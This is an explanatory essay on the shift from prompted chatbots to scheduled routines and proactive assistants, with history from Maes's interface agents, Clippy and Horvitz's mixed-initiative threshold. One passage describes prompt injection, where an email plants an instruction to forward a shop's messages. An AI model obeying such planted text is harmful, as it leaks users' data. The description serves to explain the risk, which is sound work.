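# From prompted AI to scheduled routines and proactive assistants

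## Prompts, routines and proactive assistants

An AI assistant is software that uses a language model, a program that learns patterns from large amounts of text and produces new text. When chatbots first became popular, people used them only by typing a request and reading the answer. Since 2025, companies have also let the same models run on a schedule or in response to an event. In 2026, several companies released assistants that monitor a user's email, calendar and chats, send the first message, and take on work that nobody requested.

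Cat Wu, head of product for Claude Code and Cowork at the AI company Anthropic, described this change in three stages in a May 2026 interview with the news site TechCrunch. Claude is Anthropic's language model, Claude Code is its tool for programmers, and Cowork is its tool for other office work. According to AI Directory's summary of the interview, Wu began with "synchronous" use, in which a person prompts a chatbot and gets an immediate response. The more recent stage was routines that run on their own, such as automated replies to customer support tickets. NDTV's *In The Future, AI Will Anticipate Your Needs Before You Know Them* quotes Wu's prediction for the next stage, in which Claude would learn what a person does at work and set up some of the automations itself.

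In synchronous prompting, a person asks, waits, and reads the reply before anything else happens. A routine is a saved instruction that an AI system carries out repeatedly, on a schedule or when an event occurs. Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, called routines "higher-order prompts", as Willison (2026) reported in *Live blog*. The user writes one text, which leads to many later runs. In April 2026, Anthropic gave the name "routines" to a Claude Code feature that it has since renamed "scheduled tasks", although events can also start them. A proactive assistant decides, without being asked, that something is worth saying or doing. Anthropic opened a test version of one, Duet, in October 2026. *Anthropic joins Meta and OpenAI’s personal AI assistant race with Duet* (Shao, 2026) groups it with the assistants of those two companies.

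The later stages have not replaced the earlier ones. Two months after the TechCrunch interview, Wu still recommended working back and forth with Claude Code on the most complex programming tasks and handing over the steady flow of bug reports.

### Who decides what

People at Anthropic use the word "proactive" more loosely than Wu's three stages suggest. In promoting a conference session, Anthropic (2026) described routines as turning Claude Code into a "proactive teammate", which applies the word to the second stage. In *A Fireside Chat with Cat and Thariq from the Claude Code team*, the programmer Simon Willison's (2026) transcript of an interview he conducted, Wu similarly called Claude Tag "proactive instead of reactive". Claude Tag is a version of Claude that works inside a team's channels on Slack, a workplace chat service. In Wu's example, someone tells it to monitor every bug report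 in a channel, propose a fix, and alert the engineer who last worked on that code. Claude Tag then does this for as long as the channel exists without being summoned for each bug, but a person chose the task and wrote the instruction.

The word covers four separate decisions: who or what starts a run (one stretch of work from beginning to end), who chooses the task, who writes the standing instruction that tells the model what to do each time, and who approves an action, such as sending a message or moving money, before it takes effect.

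| Decision | Synchronous prompting | Routine | Proactive assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who starts a run? | The user, every time | A schedule or event that the user selected | The assistant's software, on a timer or when new information arrives |
| Who chooses the task? | The user | The user, once, in advance | The assistant |
| Who writes the standing instruction? | Nobody; each request stands alone | The user, sometimes with the assistant's help | The assistant, within general instructions from its maker |
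| Who approves the action? | The user, after reading the reply | The user, in advance or by reviewing drafts | The user, a standing permission, or nobody, depending on the product |

By this division, Claude Tag is a routine in Wu's example, since a post in the channel starts the run and a person made the next two decisions. Who chooses the task distinguishes a proactive assistant from a routine, because either a person or the software can make the other decisions without changing the stage. A Claude Code user can press a button to run a routine immediately, and it remains a routine. The user can also choose the task and describe the routine in conversation, leaving Claude to collect the details, do part of the writing and save it.

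Of the four, approval follows the three stages least closely. Anthropic says in its documentation that a Claude Code routine runs without approval prompts, which are requests for a person to allow a specific action before it happens. The user settles everything when saving the routine. Duet, by contrast, "waits for your ok when it matters", according to Anthropic's *Claude Duet*. A proactive assistant that asks before acting can therefore give its user more control over the last step than an ordinary routine does. Software can also do the approving. Thariq Shihipar, Wu's colleague, told Willison that Claude Tag uses "auto mode", in which a second Claude model checks each proposed action against the conversation and the user's instructions.

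### The parts of the system

Both routines and proactive assistants are usually agents. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* defines an agent as a model that directs its own process and tool use, whereas older automation follows a fixed script. The agent plans, acts, observes the result and adjusts, repeating this loop until it finishes or needs human input. Anthropic divides an agent into a model, a harness, tools and an environment.

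The model produces text, including requests to use tools, but it cannot send an email or look up an order by itself. The harness is the software around the model that gives it instructions, tools, memory and limits. In Anthropic's example of an agent that files travel expenses, the harness might require the agent to flag any amount over $100, or to submit nothing until the user confirms. Tools are the services the model can use, such as email, a calendar or expense software. Without them, Claude could read a receipt but not file it. The environment is where the agent runs, together with the files, websites and systems it can reach. The same agent can access different data and do different damage on a company laptop than on a personal phone.

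Three further parts matter once work continues without a person at the keyboard.

A connector lets an assistant read from or act in another application. It can gain new abilities without changing its name. Until July 2026, Anthropic's connector for Microsoft 365 could only search and read. It then gained tools that can draft, send and organize email once a company's administrators enable them, according to Anthropic's *Release notes* (2026).

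Memory is the information the system keeps from one session to the next. For individual users, Claude stores separate entries that they can inspect, edit and delete. Claude Tag keeps one text file per channel, so a preference that one colleague states applies to everyone in that channel.

A trigger is the time, event or outside signal that starts a run. Anthropic's *Introducing routines in Claude Code* (2026) lists a schedule, a call from another program, and an event such as a change to a code repository.

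A proactive assistant also needs triggers, because a language model runs only when a program calls it. The assistant's harness has to call the model on a timer or when an email arrives, give it the new material and any relevant memory, and have it judge whether anything deserves attention. Only then can the assistant "notice" something. Unlike a routine's instruction, which names a task, a proactive assistant's instruction is open-ended and leaves the model to decide what the task is.

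### One inbox, three arrangements

Suppose the owner of a small online mug shop answers the support email herself. A customer writes that a mug arrived cracked and asks for a refund. The owner pastes the email into a chatbot and requests a polite reply. The draft offers refunds within 60 days of purchase, but the shop's limit is 30. She corrects the number, copies the text into her mail program, sends it, and issues the refund by hand. The chatbot has no connection to her inbox, orders or payment account, so she could correct its mistake before anything reached the customer.

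After a few months of pasting, she saves an instruction to check the support inbox every hour, compare new messages with the returns policy, and draft a reply to each. The schedule is the trigger, and a connector opens the inbox. She reads the drafts twice a day and sends the good ones. The instruction now has to include everything she used to add in conversation. Anthropic tells users to make a routine's prompt self-contained and explicit about what success looks like, because the routine runs on its own. If she later changes the returns policy but forgets to update the routine, every run will still use the old policy.

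A routine meant only to draft replies may also be able to send them, depending on how the owner set it up. In a Claude Code routine, Claude can use every tool of an included connector, including tools that write, without asking during the run. A new routine includes all of the user's connectors until the user removes some. If a shop ran its inbox this way through a connector that can send email, only the wording of the saved instruction would keep replies in the drafts folder. The routine would also read emails from strangers, and one of them could plant an instruction to forward the shop's last ten messages. Anthropic calls this prompt injection and does not guarantee that its defenses will stop every case. An owner who pastes in one email at a time has a chance to notice such an instruction.

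In the shop example, a proactive assistant has access to the inbox, the order records and a memory of past replies. After three weeks it finds, without being asked to look for a pattern, that refund requests for cracked mugs keep arriving and that the owner edits the drafts the same way each time, to offer a full refund with no need to return the mug. It messages her to say so, and offers a refund routine that would check each order, apply that rule and prepare the payment. Anthropic advertises Duet with a similar example, a sample morning brief that reports 27 wrong delivery orders over a weekend, with the refunds already drafted.

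The pattern in the inbox fits more than one rule. The owner may always refund cracked mugs without a return, or she may have done so that month because one batch of boxes was too thin, and would want photographs next time. An assistant that learns from her edits cannot tell which is true unless it asks or finds the reason written down somewhere.

### What "sets up" can mean

Wu's phrase about setting up automations does not make clear how much the assistant does before the user agrees. AI Directory paraphrased it as "suggest or set up helpful actions", but an assistant that only suggests actions is quite a different product from one that sets them up.

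An assistant may only suggest a routine. The shop owner gets a message saying that refund questions have become frequent and that a routine could handle them. If she ignores it, the assistant doesn't create or run anything. A bad suggestion wastes only the time she spends reading it.

The assistant may prepare the routine and wait for approval. The owner opens a draft with the instruction, trigger, connectors and spending limit filled in, and turns it on with one button. This saves her the most work for the least loss of control, provided she reads what she is approving. But she did not write it, and her one click gives standing permission, which is consent given once that covers many later actions of the same kind. She could easily miss a limit of $250 where she would have chosen $25, because the form looks complete.

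The assistant may instead switch the routine on without being asked, then tell her afterwards or leave her to discover the refunds. She can object only once the routine has begun. The assistant has then made all four decisions, unless the routine still holds each refund for her approval. An unrequested routine that only saves drafts does far less harm than one that pays out refunds.

A product can mix these approaches, suggesting some automations and starting others. Duet's promise to wait "when it matters" allows such a mix, because somebody still has to decide which actions matter, and a shop owner and a software company may decide differently.

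### When nobody is at the keyboard

An agent that is unsure during a conversation can ask the user. In Anthropic's expenses example, if a hotel charge exceeded the nightly limit, Claude might pause and ask permission to fetch the company's policy. Anthropic reports that Claude checks in with users about twice as often on complex tasks as on simple ones, while users interrupt it only slightly more. Asking works only when someone is there to answer. A routine that meets an unusual refund request overnight can either stop and leave the customer waiting or guess. Anthropic acknowledges that agents working with less oversight have more room to misread what a user intended.

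Consent also changes, because the user gives it before seeing the cases it will cover. Asking about every action does not fully solve this. Anthropic observes that when a task takes dozens of steps, users sometimes stop paying attention to the prompts, which is known as approval fatigue. Wu told Willison about reading every permission prompt "extremely carefully" when Claude Code was new, in early 2025. By July 2026, Shihipar could not remember pressing the button to allow an action. The people who receive a routine's messages have agreed to even less. Anything a Claude Code routine does through a linked account appears under the user's own name, so a customer who received such a message from the shop could not tell that the owner had never seen it.

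Mistakes also last longer. In the list of past runs, a green mark means that a Claude Code routine started and ended without a technical fault. Anthropic warns that it does not mean the task succeeded, so someone has to read the record of the run to find out. The time between an error and someone noticing it is the detection delay, and when a routine sends its own replies, the damage grows with that delay. Suppose the mug shop's routine sends the mistaken 60-day promise while the owner is away from six on Friday evening until nine on Monday morning. If one refund request arrives every three hours, 21 customers receive the promise in those 63 hours. The owner cannot unsend the emails, but she can honor the 60 days and absorb the cost, or send all 21 customers a correction. The correction would be a compensating action, a step that offsets an earlier one that cannot be undone.

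## Software that acted before being asked, 1994 to 2023

Long before language models could interpret written requests, researchers were studying when software should interrupt a person and when it should simply act. In the early 1990s Pattie Maes, a computer scientist at the MIT Media Laboratory, began building "interface agents", programs that observed how a person handled email or meetings and gradually took over some of the work. She presented the idea to a wider audience in a 1994 article. In a passage that Elon University has preserved, Maes objected that users had to start every task themselves and monitor every event. She thought this would have to change for untrained people to use computers effectively.

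### Agents that learned by watching

Some programs of the time already let people automate their email by writing rules. *Learning Interface Agents* (Maes and Kozierok, 1993) pointed out that users still had to notice that a task was worth automating, decide to write a rule, express it in an abstract language, and update it whenever their work habits changed. Engineers could instead build detailed knowledge of the user and the application into the software, but this took a lot of work, and the software could not adapt to an individual's habits.

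Maes and Kozierok's agents learned from examples. Each time the user dealt with a message, the mail agent stored what the user did along with a description of the message, including its sender, its recipients, the keywords in its subject line and whether the user had replied. When a new message arrived, the agent compared it with the stored cases, found the most similar ones (five, for example) and predicted the action they best supported. The comparison gave some details more weight than others, such as the sender's name if the user had always filed that person's messages in the same folder.

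The agent also calculated a confidence score for each prediction. The score was high if the user had taken the same action in the most similar past cases, and low if the user's actions had varied. Above a "tell-me" threshold, the agent suggested the action. Above a higher "do-it" threshold, it carried out the action without asking and added it to a report that the user could read later. Users set both thresholds separately for each type of action, so someone could let the agent file newsletters on fairly weak evidence but require near certainty before it deleted anything.

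In early tests, Maes and Kozierok tried seven calendar agents on several months' worth of meeting problems, using simulated users. All seven learned to make mostly correct predictions, with high confidence in most of the correct ones and low confidence in almost all of the wrong ones. Tests with real office workers were only beginning, and the researchers expected people's inconsistencies to slow the agents' learning. A confidence score of 0.8 meant that similar cases largely agreed, not that the agent would be right 80% of the time.

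In 1995 remarks quoted by Elon University, Maes said agents would "always make mistakes", just as people do with work delegated to them, and would have to earn users' trust gradually.

### The case for direct control

In 1997 Maes debated Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, at two conferences. *Direct Manipulation vs Interface Agents* (Shneiderman and Maes, 1997) contains excerpts from the debates. Shneiderman had coined the term "direct manipulation" in 1982 for interfaces in which a person points at visible objects, acts in small reversible steps and immediately sees the result. Dragging a file into a folder is an example.

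Shneiderman argued that people with a good display find things that nobody would have thought to program an agent to look for. His group had plotted 4,700 young offenders by age and by the number of days before officials decided on a treatment plan. The rules allowed 25 days, and the chart showed far more late cases than the officials had expected. It also showed some odd yellow lines, which the researchers took for a software bug. When they clicked on the points, they found that each line was a drug bust, in which young people had been brought in on the same day, in the same county, for narcotics possession.

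He also thought unpredictable help could be dangerous. Operators in cockpits and nuclear control rooms, he said, tend to switch off an automatic system when they are unsure what it will do, even when it could have helped them. People in an emergency fall back on what they have rehearsed, and it is hard to rehearse with software that keeps changing its behavior.

Shneiderman's central concern was responsibility. He objected that talk of intelligent, autonomous agents made the computer sound responsible for failures that a programmer or an operator had caused. He gave an example from the debate itself. A colleague had photographed it with Shneiderman's autofocus camera, and almost all the pictures were useless because the camera had focused on a poster behind the speakers. Shneiderman partly blamed himself for not explaining the camera, but he also blamed the photographer and the manufacturer,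 whose design gave too little feedback.

Shneiderman's side also held that most people want control and a sense of accomplishment, according to the debate announcement from ACM (1997), the computing society behind one of the conferences. Shneiderman asked the builders of agents to stop arguing over whose system was friendlier and measure how real users performed on real tasks.

Maes answered that people would have to delegate because they had too much to keep track of. She said she would not repair her own car even if it had a perfect interface, and did not mind giving up control over the details if a mechanic did the job reasonably well. She did not want agents to replace direct manipulation, and said users should always be able to bypass them. Some of her agents had narrow instructions. In an experimental marketplace called Kasbah, a student could tell an agent to sell a music CD within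 two months, starting at $12 and accepting no less than $9. Because the student chose the task and set the limits, the agent was closer to a routine than to a proactive assistant.

By the end, Shneiderman and Maes largely agreed. Both wanted users to understand and control what the software did, and Shneiderman accepted that programs could adapt behind the scenes, as a car engine does, so long as their visible behavior stayed predictable. But Maes had defended agents mainly for tasks where errors do little harm. When an audience member asked about medical systems and cockpits, she replied that she worked on a different kind of problem, such as suggesting web pages. Her argument therefore applies much better to software that recommends films than to software that issues refunds, which could send money to the wrong customer.

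### From Lumière to Clippy

While Maes was developing her agents, Eric Horvitz and his colleagues at Microsoft Research were studying when a program should offer help. Their project, Lumière, began in 1993. *The Lumière Project* (Horvitz, Breese and colleagues, 2013), a paper first presented in 1998, describes an early experiment in which experts played the part of the software. Volunteers worked on tasks in the Excel spreadsheet program while the experts, in another room, watched a copy of the screen and typed advice without knowing what the tasks were. The volunteers believed that an experimental help system was tracking them.

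The experts could work out what the volunteers were trying to do, but they found it difficult and were usually unsure. When they guessed wrong, volunteers took the advice seriously even though they knew the system was experimental, and often started trying out features unrelated to their problem. The experts then saw them using those features, concluded that the guess had been right, and gave more of the same advice. An assistant that learns from accepted suggestions could make the same mistake, since a user may follow a suggestion because it distracted them. With practice, the experts became more cautious and began their advice with phrases such as "if you are trying to do x".

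The researchers then built a Bayesian network, a model that links possible causes to the evidence each would tend to produce. A user who suddenly stops typing may be stuck, or her phone may have rung. Suppose she wants help at 10% of moments, and pauses at half of those moments but at only 20% of the others. After a pause, the probability that she wants help is 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.18), or about 22%. If she has also just searched through several menus, which is ten times as likely when she wants help as when she does not, the probability rises to about 74%, assuming the two clues are otherwise independent. Lumière combined many such clues and gave older actions less weight as the user moved on to other things.

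The Excel prototype estimated which of about 40 problems the user might have and, separately, whether the user would welcome help at that moment. It offered unrequested help only if the second estimate passed a threshold the user had set. The help appeared in a small window with a slider for more or fewer interruptions. If the user ignored the window, it displayed a brief apology and disappeared.

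In January 1997, Microsoft released the Office Assistant, an animated character in its Office programs. The default character was a paperclip named Clippit, which became known as Clippy. The Office Assistant drew on the Lumière prototype but left out much of it.

| | Lumière prototype | Office Assistant, 1997 |
|---|---|---|
| Range | About 40 problems in Excel | Up to thousands of user goals in each Office program |
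| Evidence from actions | Patterns of actions over time | A small set of simple, recent actions |
| Questions the user typed | Combined with evidence from actions | Analyzed separately |
| Knowledge of the user's skills | A lasting profile | None |
| Unrequested help | When the estimated probability passed the user's threshold | When a fairly simple rule applied |

The Bayesian part of the Office Assistant worked only when the user asked for help. On his web page *Lumiere Project*, Horvitz recalls that the researchers worried when they heard about the plan to use simple rules to make the character appear, because they expected it to distract people.

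Clippy's best-known rule applied when someone opened a new document in Word, typed "Dear" and a name, and pressed return. Clippy then said the user seemed to be writing a letter and offered to help. Steven Sinofsky, who worked on Office at Microsoft, calls this prompt the main mistake in _042. Clippy, The F*cking Clown_, a chapter of his online memoir, Hardcore Software. Anyone who accepted the offer got a complicated form whose options mostly went unused. The Lumière researchers had distinguished a user's goal from a user's need, meaning information or an action that would save time or effort in reaching that goal. Clippy's rule was probably right about the goal, since most people who type "Dear" and a name are writing a letter, but it was a poor guide to the need because those people had already started writing one.

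Sinofsky and Horvitz disagree about what went wrong. Sinofsky writes that the artificial intelligence "proved inadequate at the time" because Office had too many commands and too many decisions to make at any moment. He also recalls being hurt when the researcher behind the Bayesian work told *The Economist* that Microsoft had not used enough of it. The 1998 paper supports Horvitz on what Microsoft left out. It does not show that the full method would have worked throughout Office, because handling 40 problems in one program, as the prototype did, is much easier than handling thousands of goals in several. Neither man describes a trial that would settle the disagreement.

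Microsoft had tested Clippy extensively, and Sinofsky says users praised it in those tests more often than most people would now believe. A short test probably could not show how users would feel when they dismissed the same offer for the fiftieth time. In an earlier Microsoft blog post, *More about learning from the past*, he admitted that almost all of the press had panned it, although some customers still wrote in to say they loved it. Microsoft (2001) announced that its next version of Office would turn Clippy off by default.

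### Horvitz's rule for acting under uncertainty

*Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) set out a way to calculate when software should act on a guess. "Mixed-initiative" means that either the person or the software can take the next step. The paper remains influential, and Mutlu, an interaction design professor, presented it in a 2026 lecture as the foundational framework for proactive systems.

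Horvitz illustrated the method with LookOut, a program that worked inside Microsoft's email and calendar software. His team trained it on about 1,000 messages, half of them relevant to a calendar. When the user opened a message, LookOut estimated how likely she was to want to schedule something. Depending on the estimate, it did nothing, asked the user, or prepared an appointment for her to check.

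There are four possible outcomes, because the software either acts or does not, and the user either has the need or does not. Horvitz assigns each outcome a utility, which is a number for how good it is for the user. Only two differences between these numbers affect the decision. Let b be the benefit of acting, compared with doing nothing, when the need is real. Let c be the cost of acting, compared with doing nothing, when it is not. If p is the probability that the need is real, the expected gain from acting is:

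pb − (1 − p)c

Acting is better than doing nothing when this is greater than zero. That means pb must be greater than c − pc, so p(b + c) must be greater than c, and the software should act when:

p > c / (b + c)

Suppose the mug shop's assistant can prepare and send a refund. If the customer is owed the refund, sending it saves the owner 4 minutes. If not, she spends 16 minutes correcting the mistake. The break-even probability is 16 / (4 + 16), or 0.8, so the assistant should send the refund only if the chance that the customer is owed it is more than 80%.

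The assistant could also ask first. Suppose answering takes the owner 1 minute, whether or not the refund is due, and she always answers correctly. The expected gain from asking is then 4p − 1 minutes, which is positive when p is above 0.25. Acting without asking saves that minute but risks the 16-minute mistake, so it is better only when 16(1 − p) is less than 1, which means p is above 0.9375.

| Probability that the refund is due | Expected gain from asking | Expected gain from acting | Best choice |
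|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | −0.6 minutes | −14 minutes | Stay silent |
| 0.50 | 1 minute | −6 minutes | Ask |
| 0.90 | 2.6 minutes | 2 minutes | Ask |
| 0.97 | 2.9 minutes | 3.4 minutes | Act |

The option of asking raises the threshold for acting from 0.8 to 0.94. At 0.9, sending the refund would still be better than doing nothing, but asking a one-minute question would be better than either. With these numbers, if a question took more than 3.2 minutes of the owner's time, perhaps because it broke her concentration, asking would never be the best choice and the threshold for acting would return to 0.8.

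Horvitz expected the harm from an unwanted action, or from a lack of help, to vary with the situation. The threshold for acting rises when the user is concentrating on something else, because an interruption is then worse, and falls when a user in a hurry may lose more without help. Data from several LookOut users showed that they spent longer on long messages before they wanted the calendar, so the program waited longer before offering it. Users could also set the utilities or thresholds themselves. The paper makes a clear case for the method but does not report a trial of whether LookOut saved people time.

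Horvitz defined the costs in the rule as costs to the user, but a mistaken refund message also affects the customer. If the message wastes 16 minutes of the owner's time and 24 minutes of the customer's, including both raises c from 16 to 40 and the threshold for acting without asking from about 0.94 to 0.975, so an assistant that counts only the owner's time will act too readily.

The probability can be wrong as well. Suppose the assistant reports 0.95 for a group of refunds, but only 70% are due. Under the rule, it acts at 0.95, which loses the owner an average of 2 minutes per refund. Asking would have gained her an average of 1.8 minutes. The rule works only if the estimates are calibrated, meaning that about 95 of every 100 cases rated at 0.95 turn out to be real needs. Researchers have since tested language models on this judgment of when to speak up.

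The arithmetic also assumes that the owner reads every question and answers it correctly. Approval fatigue makes that less likely as the number of questions grows. If she starts pressing "yes" without reading, the questions take less of her time but no longer prevent the 16-minute mistake.

### Rules that people write themselves

Much of the automation that reached the public in the 2010s followed rules written by users, without estimating what they needed. IFTTT, short for "If This Then That", opened in 2011 and let people connect online services, and later household devices, with simple rules. For example, a user could write a rule to send a text message whenever rain was forecast. Researchers call this trigger-action programming. The action runs every time the trigger occurs, so the user has to guess future needs when writing the rule.

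Most people can learn to write such rules. Blase Ur and colleagues (2014), in *Practical Trigger-Action Programming in the Smart Home*, tested 226 people and found that even inexperienced users quickly learned to combine several triggers or actions. Predicting what a rule will do is harder. Justin Huang and Maya Cakmak (2015), in *Supporting Mental Model Accuracy in Trigger-Action Programming*, traced part of the difficulty to the difference between an event, such as rain starting, and a state, such as rain continuing. People in their research interpreted rules inconsistently and made errors when writing rules to produce a particular result. For example, a rule that closes a window when rain starts will not reopen it when the rain stops unless someone writes another rule, but a person could easily assume that it will.

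In *How Users Interpret Bugs in Trigger-Action Programming* (2019), Will Brackenbury and colleagues identified ten types of error in these rules, including problems with timing and with what users expected the system to do. They showed 153 people a set of finished rules, half of which contained errors, and asked what would happen. For most types of error, people were worse at predicting what the faulty rules would do. An assistant that offers to write automations, as Wu predicts Claude will, relieves the user of noticing the opportunity and writing the rule, two of the burdens that Maes and Kozierok described. But the user still has to judge whether a finished rule will do what she wants, which participants in this study found difficult even with short rules.

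### Google Now

In 2012 Google tried to anticipate people's needs on a much larger scale with Google Now, part of its Android phone software. The service displayed cards with information a person might be about to look for, such as traffic on the way to work, a flight delay or the progress of a parcel. It drew on the phone's location, the user's past searches and, later, confirmation emails in Gmail. Users did not have to write rules, and the cards mostly just gave information.

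Horvitz's rule helps explain why cards were a sensible place for Google to start. If a useful card saves a minute and an unwanted one takes two seconds to ignore, showing a card is worthwhile when the chance that it will be useful is above 2 / (60 + 2), or about 3%. Rebooking a delayed flight without asking would have required far more certainty.

Google withdrew the service gradually. In 2016 it introduced Google Assistant, which mainly answered spoken or typed requests, and it then phased out the Google Now name. A feed of mostly articles replaced the cards, and Google renamed it Discover in 2018. This suggests that Google shifted its effort to conversation and a content feed, and it is weak evidence that people disliked the predictions. However many people used the cards, Google's engineers had to design each type in advance, so the service could track a parcel from a confirmation email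 but could not have discovered that a shop's mugs kept arriving cracked.

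## Scheduled routines and automated customer support, 2024 to mid-2026

A user can describe a recurring job to a language model in ordinary words, and the model works out how to do it each time. Engineers therefore do not have to plan for each kind of job, as they had to with Google Now. OpenAI released a test version of scheduled tasks in ChatGPT on January 14, 2025, according to *OpenAI Enhances ChatGPT with Proactive Task Management Features* (Miller, 2026). Subscribers could ask for reminders or have ChatGPT run the same prompt repeatedly.

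### ChatGPT's scheduled tasks

In June 2026, OpenAI gave scheduled tasks their own page in ChatGPT. The feature was easy to overlook, and Bonifacic (2026), in *ChatGPT now has a hub for scheduled tasks*, admitted to never having thought of asking ChatGPT to do something later. IT Brief New Zealand reported that the page showed when each task would next run and let users pause, edit or delete it. Users could also create monitoring tasks, which check for a change and send a message only if there is something to report. In an example from OpenAI's *Scheduled tasks in ChatGPT*, a user types "Let me know when my package is delivered" and ChatGPT sets up an hourly check of that person's Gmail.

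At launch, only paying users could use the page. *ChatGPT just got a feature you'll actually use every day* (Sood, 2026) listed limits of 3 to 15 active tasks, depending on the subscription. OpenAI has since given free users three tasks, which can run at most once a day.

Early tasks had less access than an ordinary chat. Around June 2026, a user named EdoZwaan complained on OpenAI's forum (*Task connection Google sheets*) that a scheduled task could not open a spreadsheet that ChatGPT could read in conversation. According to the reply, scheduled tasks could not yet use connected services when they ran. OpenAI now describes tasks that read from and act in other applications. Some start when a Gmail or Slack message arrives, or when programmers propose a change on GitHub, a site for storing and reviewing code. These event-triggered tasks can run up to 30 times an hour. The owner of the mug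 shop could replace her hourly check with a task that starts whenever an email with "refund" in the subject line arrives.

OpenAI closed another feature, Pulse, as it opened the new page. Pulse had sent daily updates, and OpenAI suggested that its users switch to a scheduled morning briefing and set the topics, length and timing themselves, according to Pulse 2.0, a business news site unrelated to the feature.

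Some routines come from the company that provides the assistant. Connecting a financial account to ChatGPT may create a task called "Weekly finances update", and OpenAI's help page has an entry explaining why users might receive an update they did not set up. OpenAI, rather than the user or the assistant, chose this task for everyone who connected an account.

### Claude Code routines

Anthropic introduced routines on April 14, 2026. Programmers were already running Claude Code on schedules, but they had to maintain their own servers and cron jobs (commands set to run at specific times). A routine runs on Anthropic's computers, so it continues when the user's laptop is closed. In one of Anthropic's launch examples, Claude takes the top bug from a team's list at 2 a.m. each day, attempts a fix, and submits a draft for review. In another, whenever a Python library changes, Claude makes the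 matching change in a version written in the programming language Go.

InfoQ's *Anthropic Introduces Routines for Claude Code Automation* found developers enthusiastic about the idea but worried about reliability and usage limits. One hoped routines would replace the schedules in Cowork, which then ran only on the user's own machine. The two individual subscriptions Anthropic listed at launch allowed five and 15 runs a day, so a user on either would have had to pay for extra usage to check an inbox every hour.

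### One run from start to finish

Anthropic's documentation describes a routine that runs every weeknight. Claude reads the software problems reported since the last run, labels them, assigns each to a programmer, and posts a summary to Slack.

The user saves a prompt and selects the code repositories, connectors and model that every run will use. When a run begins, Claude receives the saved prompt as its assignment, but the prompt does not count as live consent. If the shop owner wrote "I approve all refunds" in a saved prompt, that would not count as her approval of a particular refund during a run.

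A trigger then starts the run. A schedule can start a run at most once an hour, and one set for nine o'clock may begin several minutes late. Another program can start a run by sending a request to the routine's own web address with a secret token. The request may include text, such as an error report, which Claude receives labeled as untrusted data. Claude acts on that text only if the saved prompt tells it to, so someone who steals the token cannot simply send new orders. A GitHub event can also start a run, and users can add filters, for instance to ignore unfinished drafts.

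Each run normally opens a fresh session and copies the code again. Claude does not carry over the conversation from the previous run, so if a routine depends on what has already been handled, Claude must check for evidence such as the labels it left on earlier reports. Other products offer a choice. For example, Raycast's *Automations* describes a desktop assistant that can add each run to an existing chat, where the model sees the results of earlier runs. This helps with a project that builds up over months, but the model also sees any early mistake in every later run.

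During the run, Claude reads and writes through the connectors. Its access to the rest of the internet depends on the environment's settings. By default, it can reach a list of common development sites, and requests to other addresses fail.

The output might be a Slack message, a set of labels or a proposed code change. Unless told otherwise in the prompt, Claude puts code changes on a separate branch, which does not affect the main version until someone merges it. The run then appears in the routine's history, with a transcript of everything Claude did. Problems such as a missing connector or a blocked website appear only in the transcript, not in the run's status. Users can also ask Claude why a routine "did nothing" that morning, and it will read the log and explain.

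### Missed runs, overlapping runs and unanswered questions

Scheduled software has always had to handle computers that are off when a task is due. The products do this differently, which affects how a user should write the prompt.

| Situation | Claude Code routine in the cloud | Claude Code task on the user's computer | Raycast automation |
|---|---|---|---|
| The run cannot start on time | If the GitHub connection has expired, skips runs for up to 72 hours, then turns off | Runs once on waking, if it missed a run in the past seven days | Runs once at the next launch, however late |
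| Another run is due before the last one ends | Starts a separate session for each GitHub event | Skips the new run | Waits, then runs once |
| An action needs approval | Waits for an answer | Waits for an answer | Waits, and can notify the user |

In Anthropic's example, a daily task on a computer that was off for six days runs only once when the computer wakes. Anthropic also warns that a task set for 9 a.m. might run at 11 p.m., and advises users to include instructions for that case in the prompt.

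Suppose the mug shop's routine runs on the owner's laptop, and its prompt tells Claude to answer emails "from the past hour". If the laptop sleeps for 12 hours, the single catch-up run covers only the last hour, and emails from the other 11 hours go unanswered. The history would still show a successful run. Telling Claude to answer every email that has no reply would avoid the gap.

A cloud routine can also miss events even when the user has made no mistake, because Anthropic caps the number of GitHub events a routine accepts each hour and drops the rest.

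Running a routine twice can be worse than not running it. Each request to a Claude Code routine's web address starts a new session, so if a monitoring program sends the same alert twice, two sessions may work on the same fault. This is harmless for actions that have the same result when repeated, such as labeling a report "urgent", a property programmers call idempotence, but not for paying a refund. The shop's payment software should therefore refuse a second refund on the same order even if the model requests it, because two sessions that start together may both check the records before either has paid.

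Approval causes a different problem, since the user may not respond for hours. Most Claude Code routines run without approval prompts, but a run can still stop if, for example, the software repeatedly blocks Claude's actions. A ChatGPT task likewise pauses when it needs approval to send a message or change outside data. The pause prevents an unwanted action but also delays the rest of the work. For tasks on the user's computer, Anthropic recommends a trial run immediately after setup so the user can give standing permission for recurring actions. Some tools require approval on every call, however, and a routine that depends on one will stall each time.

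### What a model adds to a script

A programmer could automate part of the mug shop's inbox without a language model. A conventional script could search each email for the word "refund", look up the order number, and compare the purchase date with the shop's 30-day limit. Given the same email and records, it would do the same thing every time, and the owner could test it thoroughly before relying on it. But it would miss an email that says "my mug came in three pieces, what now?", because that message contains neither "refund" nor the order number. A model can recognize the complaint, find the order from the sender's address, and write an appropriate reply.

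In exchange, the owner gives up some predictability. Princeton University's *HAL Reliability Evaluation* found that agents repeating a task tended to choose similar kinds of action but perform them in a different order, and that their computing use varied widely between runs. The order may not matter when one routine labels bug reports, but it does if another pays a refund before checking the date.

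A model may also rely on common sense when a company wants it to follow a rule. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) simulated customer service for an online shop and an airline. One language model played the customer and another played the agent, which had a written policy and tools for changing orders or bookings. When the researchers removed the policy, the success rate of GPT-4o, OpenAI's leading model at the time, fell only from 61.2% to 56.8% on the shop's tasks, which suggested that it had mostly been doing what seemed sensible rather than consulting the policy. On the airline's tasks, where rules such as baggage allowances are hard to guess, the rate fell from 33.2% to 10.8%. Such a model would do well at an ordinary shop, but it might offer refunds for 60 days, as the chatbot did in the mug shop example, if that seemed normal.

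Companies can combine the two. The model reads the message and writes the reply, while ordinary code checks the date and enforces the spending limit. τ-bench works partly like this. Its software rejects a payment method that is not in the customer's profile, but the agent has to work out how many bags a passenger must pay for.

### Klarna's support assistant

Automated customer support resembles an event-triggered routine. A customer's message starts the run, the company has already chosen the task and written the instructions, and no employee reads the reply before it goes out. Companies also track the results, which makes support the best-documented use of unattended language models.

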